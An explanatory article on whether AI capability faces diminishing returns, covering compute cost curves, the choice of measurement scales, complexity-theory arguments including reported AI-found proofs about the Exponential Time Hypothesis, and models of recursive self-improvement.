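# Diminishing returns to intelligence: whether greater AI capability requires disproportionately more computation and data

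## What it means for each gain in intelligence to cost more

Diminishing returns to intelligence is the hypothesis that each further gain in an artificial intelligence (AI) system's abilities requires more computation, data or research than the gain before it. Economists say returns are diminishing when each further unit of input adds less output than the last, as when a farmer keeps spreading fertiliser on the same field. The hypothesis bears on whether AI's recent progress, which came with enormous growth in spending on computer chips, can continue. It also bears on an older dispute over whether AI will lead to an "intelligence explosion". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design an even better machine, and that such an explosion would unquestionably follow. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the process may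 slow down and stop.

### The cost curve

A cost curve shows the resources a system needs to reach each level of performance. The main resource is compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Creating a model takes training compute, and each use of it takes inference compute. The other big resource is data, the text and other examples a model learns from.

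Cost curves can rise in very different ways. The table sets the cost of level 1 at one unit and follows four curves upward.

| Shape of the curve | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 5 | Level 10 | Level 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Polynomial (square of the level) | 1 | 4 | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| Polynomial (20th power of the level) | 1 | about 1 million | about 95 trillion | 10^20 | about 10^26 |
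| Exponential (doubles at each level) | 1 | 2 | 16 | 512 | 524,288 |

Resources grow super-linearly with performance on every curve here except the linear one, so doubling performance takes more than twice the resources. On the exponential curve, performance grows logarithmically with resources, so each doubling of resources adds one level, whether they rise from 1 to 2 or from 262,144 to 524,288. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

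Altman meant this as good news. But the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that if returns are logarithmic, steady gains require exponentially more compute. Computer scientists usually take that as a sign that a problem is intractable, at least by the method in hand. People noticed clear leaps from OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and each new model took about 70 times as much compute as the one before.

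Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the computation it requires grows polynomially, and intractable if it grows exponentially. The third row of the table shows why that rule can mislead. Ord derived the 20th power in that row from OpenAI's 2020 measurements of how language models improve with compute, taking accuracy as the inverse of prediction error. A 20th power is polynomial, so it counts as tractable, yet it exceeds the exponential curve in the bottom row up to level 144. The polynomials that computer scientists have in mind rarely have powers above 3.

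Economists compare curves at a single point using elasticity, the percentage change in an output that results from a one percent change in an input. For a power law, in which output varies as a fixed power of input, the elasticity is that power. If the compute required rises as the square of performance, performance rises as the square root of compute, so one percent more compute raises performance by about half a percent. If the compute required rises as the 20th power of performance, one percent more compute raises performance by about a twentieth of a percent. When returns are logarithmic, the elasticity is not fixed. On the exponential curve in the table, it falls from about 0.14 at level 10 to half that at level 20.

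### Three relations that are easy to confuse

"Returns to intelligence" can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about it are often talking about different ones.

The table shows how resources turn into performance. Runners see a similar relation between training and race times. The first months of training take minutes off a new runner's 10-kilometre time, but later it takes whole seasons to cut a few more seconds.

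Small gains in performance can produce much larger gains in useful results. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), gives the example of footballers. The greatest players do not run ten times faster or kick ten times harder than ordinary professionals, but their earnings and number of championships can differ by orders of magnitude.

Research produces better algorithms, which bring lasting gains, though further research may bring smaller ones. A better algorithm raises algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. It reduces the compute needed for every level of capability, but does not necessarily change how fast that requirement grows from one level to the next. For example, if efficiency triples at every level, each level takes a third of the compute it did before, but may still take twice as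 much as the level below.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give each relation its own equation, because returns can be poor in one and excellent in another. Suppose intelligence rises one level with every doubling of compute. If each level doubles the value of the work a system does, value grows in proportion to compute. If each level triples it, doubling compute triples the value, and a company gets increasing returns to spending even though intelligence grows only logarithmically with compute.

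Altman wrote that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", and concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. He is raising that money himself, and the evidence for his claim is thin. OpenAI has published two graphs in which its compute and its revenue both roughly triple each year. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord replied that revenue more likely determines how much compute the company can afford than the reverse. There is also a long record of benefits growing more slowly than computing power. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, observed in a 2018 post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy that computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades without making anyone ten billion times happier or healthier. In medicine, each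 doubling of computing power helps researchers find drugs and evaluate treatments, but health still improves slowly.

### The answer depends on the unit

The table is based on the assumption that performance levels are equally spaced, so that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. Nobody has such a scale for intelligence.

Felten's 2018 post showed that the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for over thirty years, while the hardware and algorithms behind them improved exponentially. Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64 percent. Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo is really an exponential in quality.

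In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten acknowledged that exponentiating Elo ratings produces a second scale, which he called ExpElo. With the usual constants, a player's ExpElo is 10 raised to the power of Elo/400. Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings, and ExpElo from their ratio. If two players have ExpElo ratings a and b, the first player's expected score is a/(a + b). A lead of 100 Elo points is an ExpElo ratio of about 1.78, which gives an expected score of 1.78/2.78, or 64 percent, the same as under Elo. The two scales give the same prediction for every game, but they describe progress differently. Felten's figure of about 50 Elo points a year is linear growth in Elo and exponential growth of about a third a year in ExpElo.

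The choice of scale can also move a program from one row of the cost table to another. Suppose a chess program gains 60 Elo points with every doubling of compute. The compute it needs then grows exponentially with Elo. In ExpElo, 60 points is a factor of about 1.41, the square root of two, so compute grows only as the square of strength. If the program gained 120 points per doubling, compute would still grow exponentially with Elo but linearly with ExpElo. Whether the growth is "super-linear" depends on both the curve and the unit. The same holds for any other measure, since any score that grows linearly can be exponentiated into one that grows exponentially.

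Felten nevertheless thought that Elo was the natural measure. Arpad Elo devised the scale long before anybody was arguing about AI, chess officials adopted it, and the U.S. Chess Federation sorts its players into classes 200 Elo points wide, so Felten saw no reason to switch. This is a reasonable argument about how chess players talk, but a weaker one about how much better one player is than another, because evenly spaced classes are also a convention. ExpElo, which statisticians know as Bradley–Terry strength, also has properties that Elo lacks. Lewis points out that it has a true zero and meaningful multiples, so doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent.

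Sami Liedes, a commenter on Felten's post, argued that intelligences can only be ranked, so any number attached to them is arbitrary and its growth rate is no evidence of a trend. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess but not for tasks with an obvious measure, such as the share of images that a recognition system gets wrong. But a fall in that error rate from 2 percent to 1 percent can be described as a gain of one percentage point or as a halving of mistakes, and nothing about the images makes one description the right one. Liedes therefore has the stronger argument, at least for claims about intelligence in general.

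Current measures of AI have the same problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks, has risen in nearly straight lines. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, has risen exponentially. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. Lewis argues that the two graphs are essentially the same picture with a transformed axis. Lewis also points out that, read literally, the exponential graph makes the update from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lizka Vaintrob, in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, is less concerned about time horizons, because hours of work are at least a real quantity, but thinks most benchmark scores can't support any conclusions about slopes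 or speed-ups. Measures also differ on whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three out of four metrics.

In late 2026, developers still disagreed about how to measure intelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare models by pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text before any later training. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied with figures that the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 has a lower, and therefore better, loss of 0.876 but scores 137. The two measures rank o1 and GPT-4.5 in opposite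 order, so the disagreement is about more than units.

### What a change of unit leaves alone

Some questions have the same answer on any scale that ranks systems in the same order. The most useful is how much input it takes to reach a named ability, such as beating the world chess champion or passing a particular medical exam. A system either has the ability or does not, and the input is measured in FLOP or dollars, which do have proper units. Vaintrob likewise accepts the question "can a model do X yet?" while rejecting most of the arithmetic people do on benchmark scores.

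Even if the dollar cost of AI capability rises exponentially, a particular level of capability is out of reach only if it costs more than the money available. Ord explains in an essay for Forethought that the people who bet on scaling early saw that training runs thousands of times larger than any before them would still fit within a big company's budget, and that the payoff might be worth far more than the cost.

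The strength of a feedback loop also doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. Suppose better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms faster. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities around this loop and add the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. The total is the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by one percent. If the total is above one, the growth rate keeps rising even with no extra people or hardware. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential, and if it is below one, growth slows.

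The result of this calculation doesn't depend on the unit of capability. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI, and on that scale a one percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 percent. If capability is measured by the ECI itself, the same gain raises it by only about 0.04 percent for a model that scores 150. But a one percent increase in capability then has 150 times as large an effect on research, so multiplying the effect of efficiency on capability by the effect of capability on research gives the same result.

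The test detects only acceleration in algorithmic efficiency, measured by the compute it saves. Whether intelligence itself accelerates depends on the scale used to measure it. In his first chess post for Princeton CITP, Felten imagined a machine whose intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. After time T, its intelligence is roughly T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth, and Felten did not consider this an explosion. On an exponential scale such as ExpElo, the same machine's intelligence grows roughly as T to the power T, which is faster than any exponential.

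### Why forecasters care

Exponential growth in inputs always ends, because budgets, power stations and chip factories are finite. Ord cites estimates that each year training compute has grown about fourfold and better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold. Ten more years of fourfold growth would multiply compute by about a million. If returns are logarithmic, progress from compute depends on compute continuing to multiply, so running data centres at a constant size, however large, would bring no further gains from this source.

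Better methods could fill the gap. By Ord's figures, they account for about 40 percent of the growth in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. New ways of using compute might also arrive as the gains from old ones shrink, making the long trend a series of stacked S-shaped curves, as happened with computer chips. Ord considers this possible but does not assume it. In February 2026 he guessed that scaling would be about half as important to progress as it had been since 2020, with an appreciable slowdown starting in 2027 rather than immediately. Cunningham and colleagues also note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute, so a forecaster who expects a shortage of chips cannot assume that algorithmic progress would continue at the same rate.

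## The argument from hard computational problems

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. It offers the most precise version of the claim that greater ability requires ever more computation. Some simply stated problems, even at modest sizes, need more steps than any computer could finish, at least by methods that always work. If the tasks that matter to an intelligent machine are like this, an enormous increase in computation would let it solve only slightly larger ones.

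### What makes a problem hard

The input to the 3-SAT problem is a set of on/off switches (the variables) and a list of rules (the clauses). Each rule concerns at most three switches, such as "switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on, or switch 9 is on". The task is to decide whether any combination of switch settings obeys every rule. The obvious method is to try every combination, but n switches have 2^n of them. For 100 switches that is about 10^30, and a machine trying a billion billion combinations a second would need about 40,000 years.

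The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With only 20 cities, there are about 60 million billion different routes.

The class P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because checking a setting against all the rules takes polynomial time. The travelling salesman problem is also in NP if the question is whether a route shorter than, say, 10,000 kilometres exists.

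A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Both 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem are NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for either would show that P and NP are the same class. Nearly all specialists believe the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

These classes usually describe the worst case. An algorithm's running time at size n is the most steps it takes on any input of that size. The table shows, in rounded figures, the largest problem a machine is guaranteed to finish under three rates of growth.

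| Steps needed at size n | With a billion steps | With a trillion steps | With a million billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 2^√n | 900 | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| n^3 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

If solving time grows as 2^n, a thousand times more compute adds about ten variables to the largest problem that can be solved, because 2^10 is about a thousand. If time grows as n^3, the same increase allows a problem ten times as large. The middle row illustrates a case between these two and is not a published bound for 3-SAT or the travelling salesman problem.

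### From hard problems to weak machines

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, wrote that theorists have proved some problems will always be challenging or even impossible for computers. He concluded that people who can push forward the boundary of hard problems "need never fear for lack of work".

Keith Adams, who worked at Facebook's AI laboratory from its start in 2013, made a longer case in 2025, in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. Adams argues that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because the word has no technical definition. Hardness does have one, and results about it apply to every possible algorithm, no matter how intelligent its inventor is. A superintelligence would therefore face the same limits as people. Adams also suggests basing AI safety on hard problems, much as cryptographers build codes that an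 attacker can break only by solving one.

The essayist Gwern reconstructed the reasoning behind such claims in Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*. It has five main premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve, from planning to proving theorems and playing Go, are in hard classes such as NP-hard.
2. Anybody can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. So the best agent solves only slightly larger ones than the rest.
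4. Solving slightly larger ones earns only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

It follows that no single AI system would matter much. If we also assume that many small effects add up to a small one, AI as a whole would not matter much either. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but thinks the premises are questionable or false.

Showing that AI will have small effects requires every premise of the argument. The premises up to and including the claim that the best agent solves only slightly larger problems are enough to show that compute has diminishing returns.

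### Typical cases and good-enough answers

NP-hardness describes a problem's worst inputs, which people rarely encounter. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, says in an interview in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* (2026) that engineers routinely solve satisfiability problems, especially to verify that hardware and software behave as intended. Gwern cites a 2012 planning program by Jussi Rintanen that solved a satisfiability problem with 19.89 million variables and 70 million rules in 14.5 seconds. Trying every combination of values would have taken up to 2^19,890,000 attempts, but the problem was not difficult despite its size, because the program never had to take back a guess.

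Small problems can be hard too, even when nobody designs them to be. Random 3-SAT problems usually have a solution if they have fewer than about 4.26 clauses per variable, and usually don't if they have more. Near that ratio, problems with only several hundred variables are hard for solvers. Neither the number of variables nor the problem's complexity class is a good predictor of how long a solver will take.

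Many tasks also don't need the best answer. Researchers have found provably shortest tours of up to 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the optimum. They could prove this without finding the optimum because they had separately calculated a lower limit on the length of any tour. On a 10,000-kilometre route, that gap is less than five kilometres.

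This reply works better against the idea that machines can't do hard tasks than against diminishing returns. Gwern notes that the last fraction of a percentage point can take enormous amounts of computation, which is what diminishing returns means. Some problems are also hard to approximate. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) rederives such a result for the version of 3-SAT that aims to satisfy as many rules as possible. If a standard conjecture is true, even getting within some fixed percentage of the best score takes nearly exponential time in the worst case.

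Specialised methods can avoid limits that apply to general ones. An algorithm that sorts a list of n items only by comparing pairs needs about n log n steps, but if the items are whole numbers of limited length, an algorithm that uses their digits can finish in time proportional to n. People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a human worker at finding its way around, so the owner puts barcodes on the floor for it to read.

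Protein folding illustrates several of these replies. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Ramez Naam, whose calculations about self-improving machines prompted Gwern's essay, listed some forms of protein folding as exponentially difficult. Theorists have proved that finding the lowest-energy fold of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard in simplified models. But in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them.

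AlphaFold 2 learned from protein shapes that biologists had already measured and from related proteins in other species, and it didn't solve the general problem. Natural proteins are also easier cases, because a chain that took exponentially long to fold would be useless to a cell. The NP-hardness proofs still hold, but they are about chains whose shapes biologists seldom need to predict. AlphaFold 2 helped much less with proteins that have no single fixed shape.

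Gwern points out that Myhrvold's own examples count against his argument. Myhrvold named chess and Go as games that machines already played at superhuman levels, yet both are hard in the sense that was supposed to protect mathematicians. Strictly, the hardness results concern perfect play on boards of any size. No program plays perfect Go even on the standard board, but a program can beat every human by making fewer mistakes.

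### How much further the best solver gets

Complexity classes leave out constant factors, which depend on the quality of the code and the speed of the machine. Gwern argues that careful programming and specialised chips can speed up a calculation by several orders of magnitude, which may let one agent handle problems twice or ten times as large as another's. The table shows that this holds for n^3 but not for 2^n, where a millionfold advantage adds only 20 variables to the largest problem an agent can handle.

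Better algorithms can lower the base of the exponential. Before October 2026, the best methods for deciding 3-SAT took roughly 1.31^n steps in the worst case. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in compute adds about 26 variables instead of ten, but each multiplication of compute still adds only a fixed number of variables. The premise that the best agent gets only slightly further is sound for tasks that take exponential time and need an exact answer.

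Gwern also replies that the premise assumes fixed resources, when a capable agent, whether a company or a machine, can acquire more. But acquiring more resources doesn't change how steeply the required computation rises, and whether resources can grow fast enough to keep up is an economic question outside complexity theory.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Gwern quotes, adds that limits of this kind apply to brains as well as computers. To outdo people, machines would only need rules of thumb that are less imperfect than the ones people inherited from evolution. They wouldn't need to solve every NP problem quickly.

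The last two premises, about rewards and their long-run effects, fail wherever a small advantage captures the entire reward. Gwern illustrates this by comparing brains. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, and a cat has about 11 times as many as a mouse, but it is hard to believe that their intelligence grew in proportion. Humans have 113 times as many neurons as cats and have remade the planet. We have no scale for measuring a fly's intelligence, so the comparison can't establish how fast intelligence grows with neuron count, but it does show that poor returns to extra neurons are compatible with very large consequences.

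Many small effects can also add up to a large one. Training a world-class Go player takes 15 years or more and a search through millions of children, while anyone who has DeepMind's AlphaZero can copy it. Even machines no smarter than people could change an economy if there were billions of them.

### Problems that stay hard for everyone

The argument from hardness is still strong for some problems. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If the errors double every day, measurements that are a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only about ten days, and a further thousandfold improvement adds another ten. A smarter forecaster faces the same limit, because longer forecasts require more precise information about the present, which reasoning alone cannot supply.

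Mathematicians have also proved some limits that no advance in AI can remove. No program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Perfect play in chess, generalised to boards of any size, takes exponential time whether or not P equals NP.

The argument leaves open whether an agent has to solve the hard problem directly. Gwern cites a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that people will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. For example, an engineer can keep an inverted pendulum upright by correcting it many times a second, without a long-range forecast of where it would fall.

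Adams's best example is cryptography, since a code's designer picks problems that are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst ones. By Gwern's account, the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency show that the agency rarely had to solve such problems, because it could intercept computers in the post to implant hardware, exploit software bugs and obtain keys through legal orders. A plan that relied on hard problems to contain a superintelligence would have to block all of those other routes as well.

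### How much of the hardness anyone has proved

The theorems of complexity theory are settled, as Adams says, but most of them are conditional. A proof that a problem is NP-hard shows that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for thousands of others. The claim that no such algorithm exists is a conjecture. Adams acknowledges this but treats it as a tiny gap, arguing that all serious people who study the question believe P and NP are different.

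Theorists can prove very little without relying on conjectures. They often study circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, because a problem that needs a large circuit also needs a long running time. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that nobody has shown that any problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the size of the input. Proving exponential growth would require a far stronger result.

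Restricted machines are easier to reason about. Chukhin studies a problem that starts with k lists, each containing n strings of zeros and ones. A solution picks one string from each list so that in every position at least one of the chosen strings has a zero. Trying all combinations takes n^k attempts. Chukhin proved that a circuit with any fixed number of layers can't do much better, provided the strings aren't too short. Ordinary computers aren't limited to a fixed number of layers, so the result doesn't rule out a much faster program.

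In November 2026 AI also supplied an important hardness proof, which concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers use a shortcut to calculate large determinants quickly, but the full formula for a 13-by-13 permanent has more than six billion terms. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model proved the conjecture, which means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size. The proof passed verification in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of an argument. Valiant's conjecture is the algebraic counterpart of P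 versus NP, and its proof leaves P versus NP open.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its disproof

Even a proof that P and NP differ would not rule out surprisingly fast algorithms. 3-SAT, for example, could still be solvable in n^(log n) steps, with the logarithm in base 2. For 1,000 variables, that is about 10^30 steps, compared with 10^301 for trying every combination of values. Theorists who wanted to know how hard a problem was therefore needed a stronger assumption.

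In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, there is a constant ε greater than zero for which no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in O(2^(εn)) steps, where the O allows for a constant factor. Researchers had already found algorithms that lowered the base of the exponential below 2, but if ETH is true, the base can't get arbitrarily close to 1. Under a stronger version, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which covers rules of any fixed length k, the base must approach 2 as k grows.

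Hundreds of papers used these hypotheses to prove that no algorithm could perform a particular task in databases, biology or geometry much faster than existing ones. Anthropic counted more than 800 such papers, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* (2026).

Both hypotheses are false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved ETH. The model found the proof on 16 October and OpenAI verified it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* (2026). A few hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic announced that its own model had also disproved ETH on 16 October, with a proof in Lean.

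Both algorithms solve a harder task than 3-SAT, since they count the settings that obey all the rules instead of deciding whether there is one. Brunner and colleagues give the running time, for rules of any fixed length, as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent is n divided by a quantity that grows without limit, so it eventually falls below εn for any positive ε, which contradicts ETH. The Lean version of OpenAI's proof has a slightly weaker bound, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* (2026) explains, but that bound still refutes the hypothesis.

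The divisor grows extremely slowly. If the constant hidden in the O were 1 and the logarithms were natural, the exponent for a million variables would be about 706,000 instead of 1,000,000. The running time would match that of the older 1.31^n methods for deciding 3-SAT only at close to 10^80 variables, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### How the new algorithms work

In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explain one of OpenAI's methods with an example small enough to check by hand. The example has three switches and two rules. The first rule requires at least one of switches 1 and 2 to be on, and the second requires the same of switches 2 and 3. For each setting of the switches, a rule scores 1 if the setting obeys it and 0 if not, and the method multiplies the two scores. Adding these products over all eight settings gives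 the number of settings that obey both rules, which is five.

If the rules had no switch in common, the algorithm could count the good settings for each rule separately and multiply the counts. But both rules use switch 2, so the algorithm replaces it, in the second rule only, with (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. At T = 0 the second rule is unchanged. At T = 1 it uses only switch 3, so the problem splits into two independent parts, one with three good settings and the other with one good setting, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3.

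Between these points the total follows the straight line 5 − 2T. The answer is the total at T = 0, where the algorithm can't split the problem. But it can calculate the line's height (3) and slope (−2) at T = 1, and follow the line back to T = 0, where the total is 5.

A large problem gives a curve of high degree instead of a line, so the algorithm needs many readings at values of T where the problem splits. The splits are also imperfect because some rules still depend on switches in other parts, so the algorithm has to go through the possible values of summaries such as "how many switches in part 3 are on". Smaller parts take less work to count but need more summaries, and using fewer values of T means calculating more rates of change at each. OpenAI's proof balances these amounts of work so that all of them stay well below 2^n. A different method in an appendix, which combines tables of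 numbers along a network, gives the slightly better running time quoted above.

Anthropic's algorithm also combines tables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes it as a recursion in which each level squares the number of tables and divides the exponent by a constant factor of about 1.4. Halving the exponent therefore takes two levels and raises the number of tables to the fourth power, so the method that disproved ETH also has steeply diminishing returns.

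### What the disproof leaves standing

Neither algorithm makes any real problem easier. Dias and Lima traced the constants through the better of OpenAI's two proofs. For problems with at most a few rules per switch, the proof guarantees a faster running time than trying every setting only when the total number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits, which makes the problem too large for any computer to write down.

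Majdoddin calculated the problem size at which Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best older ones. For counting problems with as many rules as switches, he lowered that size from 2^33,858 rules to about 2^420, or roughly 10^126. For 3-SAT in general, his estimate is still about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Tuning the algorithm won't close the gap, because he proved that, by his model of the running time, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's recursion can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. OpenAI said that practical improvements would take significant further research, in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* (2026).

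Other theoretical advances of that month had similarly little practical use. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams disproved a conjecture that it takes about n^2 steps to decide whether any three of n given whole numbers add up to zero. Chukhin gives their running time as n^1.9992. Ignoring constant factors, that saves less than 2 percent of the steps for a billion numbers.

OpenAI's models also found a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) in about n^2.25 steps, where the schoolbook method takes n^3. For 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, the formulas differ by a factor of a thousand. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work of training and running AI models, so a real speed-up of that size would be very valuable. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, reported in October that nobody had yet found a case in which the new method was faster in practice. Gwern's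 objection to the pessimists, that such formulas leave out constant factors, also applies to optimistic claims based on this result.

The theory of hardness survived better than the first headlines suggested. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that around 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* (2026). But Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old bounds need only a small adjustment. They go back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, and prove that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't violate this hypothesis, because their exponent, n divided by roughly the square root of its logarithm, eventually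 exceeds n^(1−ε) for any such ε.

Some planar networks have a closed route that visits each of their n points exactly once. For the problem of finding such a route, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) rules out any algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than √n. The older hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49, or any other power of n below one half.

The new methods don't carry over to every NP-hard problem either. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses problems whose solutions must form a connected network. The natural way to translate this requirement into 3-SAT uses about n log n variables for a network of n points, and the extra factor of log n more than cancels the saving of roughly √(log n) in the exponent.

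So the disproof hardly affects the argument that more compute helps little on hard problems. That argument relied on NP-hardness. The new algorithms do not run in polynomial time, and P versus NP remains open. For problems of any size a real computer could handle, more compute allows as few extra variables as it did before.

The disproof of ETH does weaken the appeal to expert belief. Specialists widely accepted ETH for 27 years, and AI models at two companies disproved it on the same day. The consensus was never complete, as Williams had long doubted the stronger version. Most theorists would also say that P and NP being different is a much safer bet than ETH was, and the proof of Valiant's conjecture fits that view. Still, the pinhole looks wider than it did when Adams wrote, because a limit that rests on nobody having found a better algorithm is less secure when machines can search for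 one.

Linear programming was fast in practice decades before anyone proved that it could be fast in the worst case. It means choosing quantities that give the best total under a list of limits, such as the cheapest animal feed that contains enough of each nutrient. The simplex method, used since the 1940s, moves along the edges of a many-sided shape from corner to corner until no neighbouring corner is better. The usual versions take exponentially many steps on some specially constructed inputs, but they are fast on the problems that businesses have. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan published an algorithm that takes polynomial time on every input, which put linear programming in P and showed that the exponential worst cases were due to the simplex method rather than the problem itself.

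## Models in which each smarter mind is harder to design

Success at designing a mind, unlike success at other hard problems in computer science, provides a better problem-solver for the next attempt. I. J. Good based his 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion on this feedback, and concluded that the first machine far smarter than any person would be the last invention people needed to make.

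Good did not say how large each improvement would be. The argument in *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), depends on an assumption he called the proportionality thesis, which is that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build another at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 49 such steps, the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as a person.

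Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to this process. A gain of 10 percent might lead to a gain of 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Compounded, these gains never exceed about 21 percent in total, however many generations there are. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) also pointed out that a machine could improve itself infinitely many times without ever doubling its intelligence.

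Whether intelligence reaches a ceiling depends on how fast the gains shrink. If the nth generation's gain is 10 percent divided by n (10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent and so on), intelligence rises without limit, though it takes more than 600 generations to double.

Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that the fairly small difference in their design ability was the difference between inventing a computer and inventing nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad considers this defence too brief for such a strong claim, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper. The example suggests that a somewhat better designer can achieve far more, but it is no evidence of how much harder the next design will be. The thesis fails if difficulty rises faster than ability.

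### Naam's calculation

Ramez Naam, a novelist who used to work in computing, tried to quantify that difficulty in two guest posts for the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross in early 2014. In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) called the posts excellent but disagreed with them. Naam assumed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises as the square of its intelligence. He calculated that a machine twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design one only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

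This figure comes from setting the team's intelligence at 1 and the machine's at 2. The machine can manage a design twice as difficult as the team can. Under the square law, a mind twice as difficult to design is only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent, and 1.41 is about 70 percent of the machine's 2.

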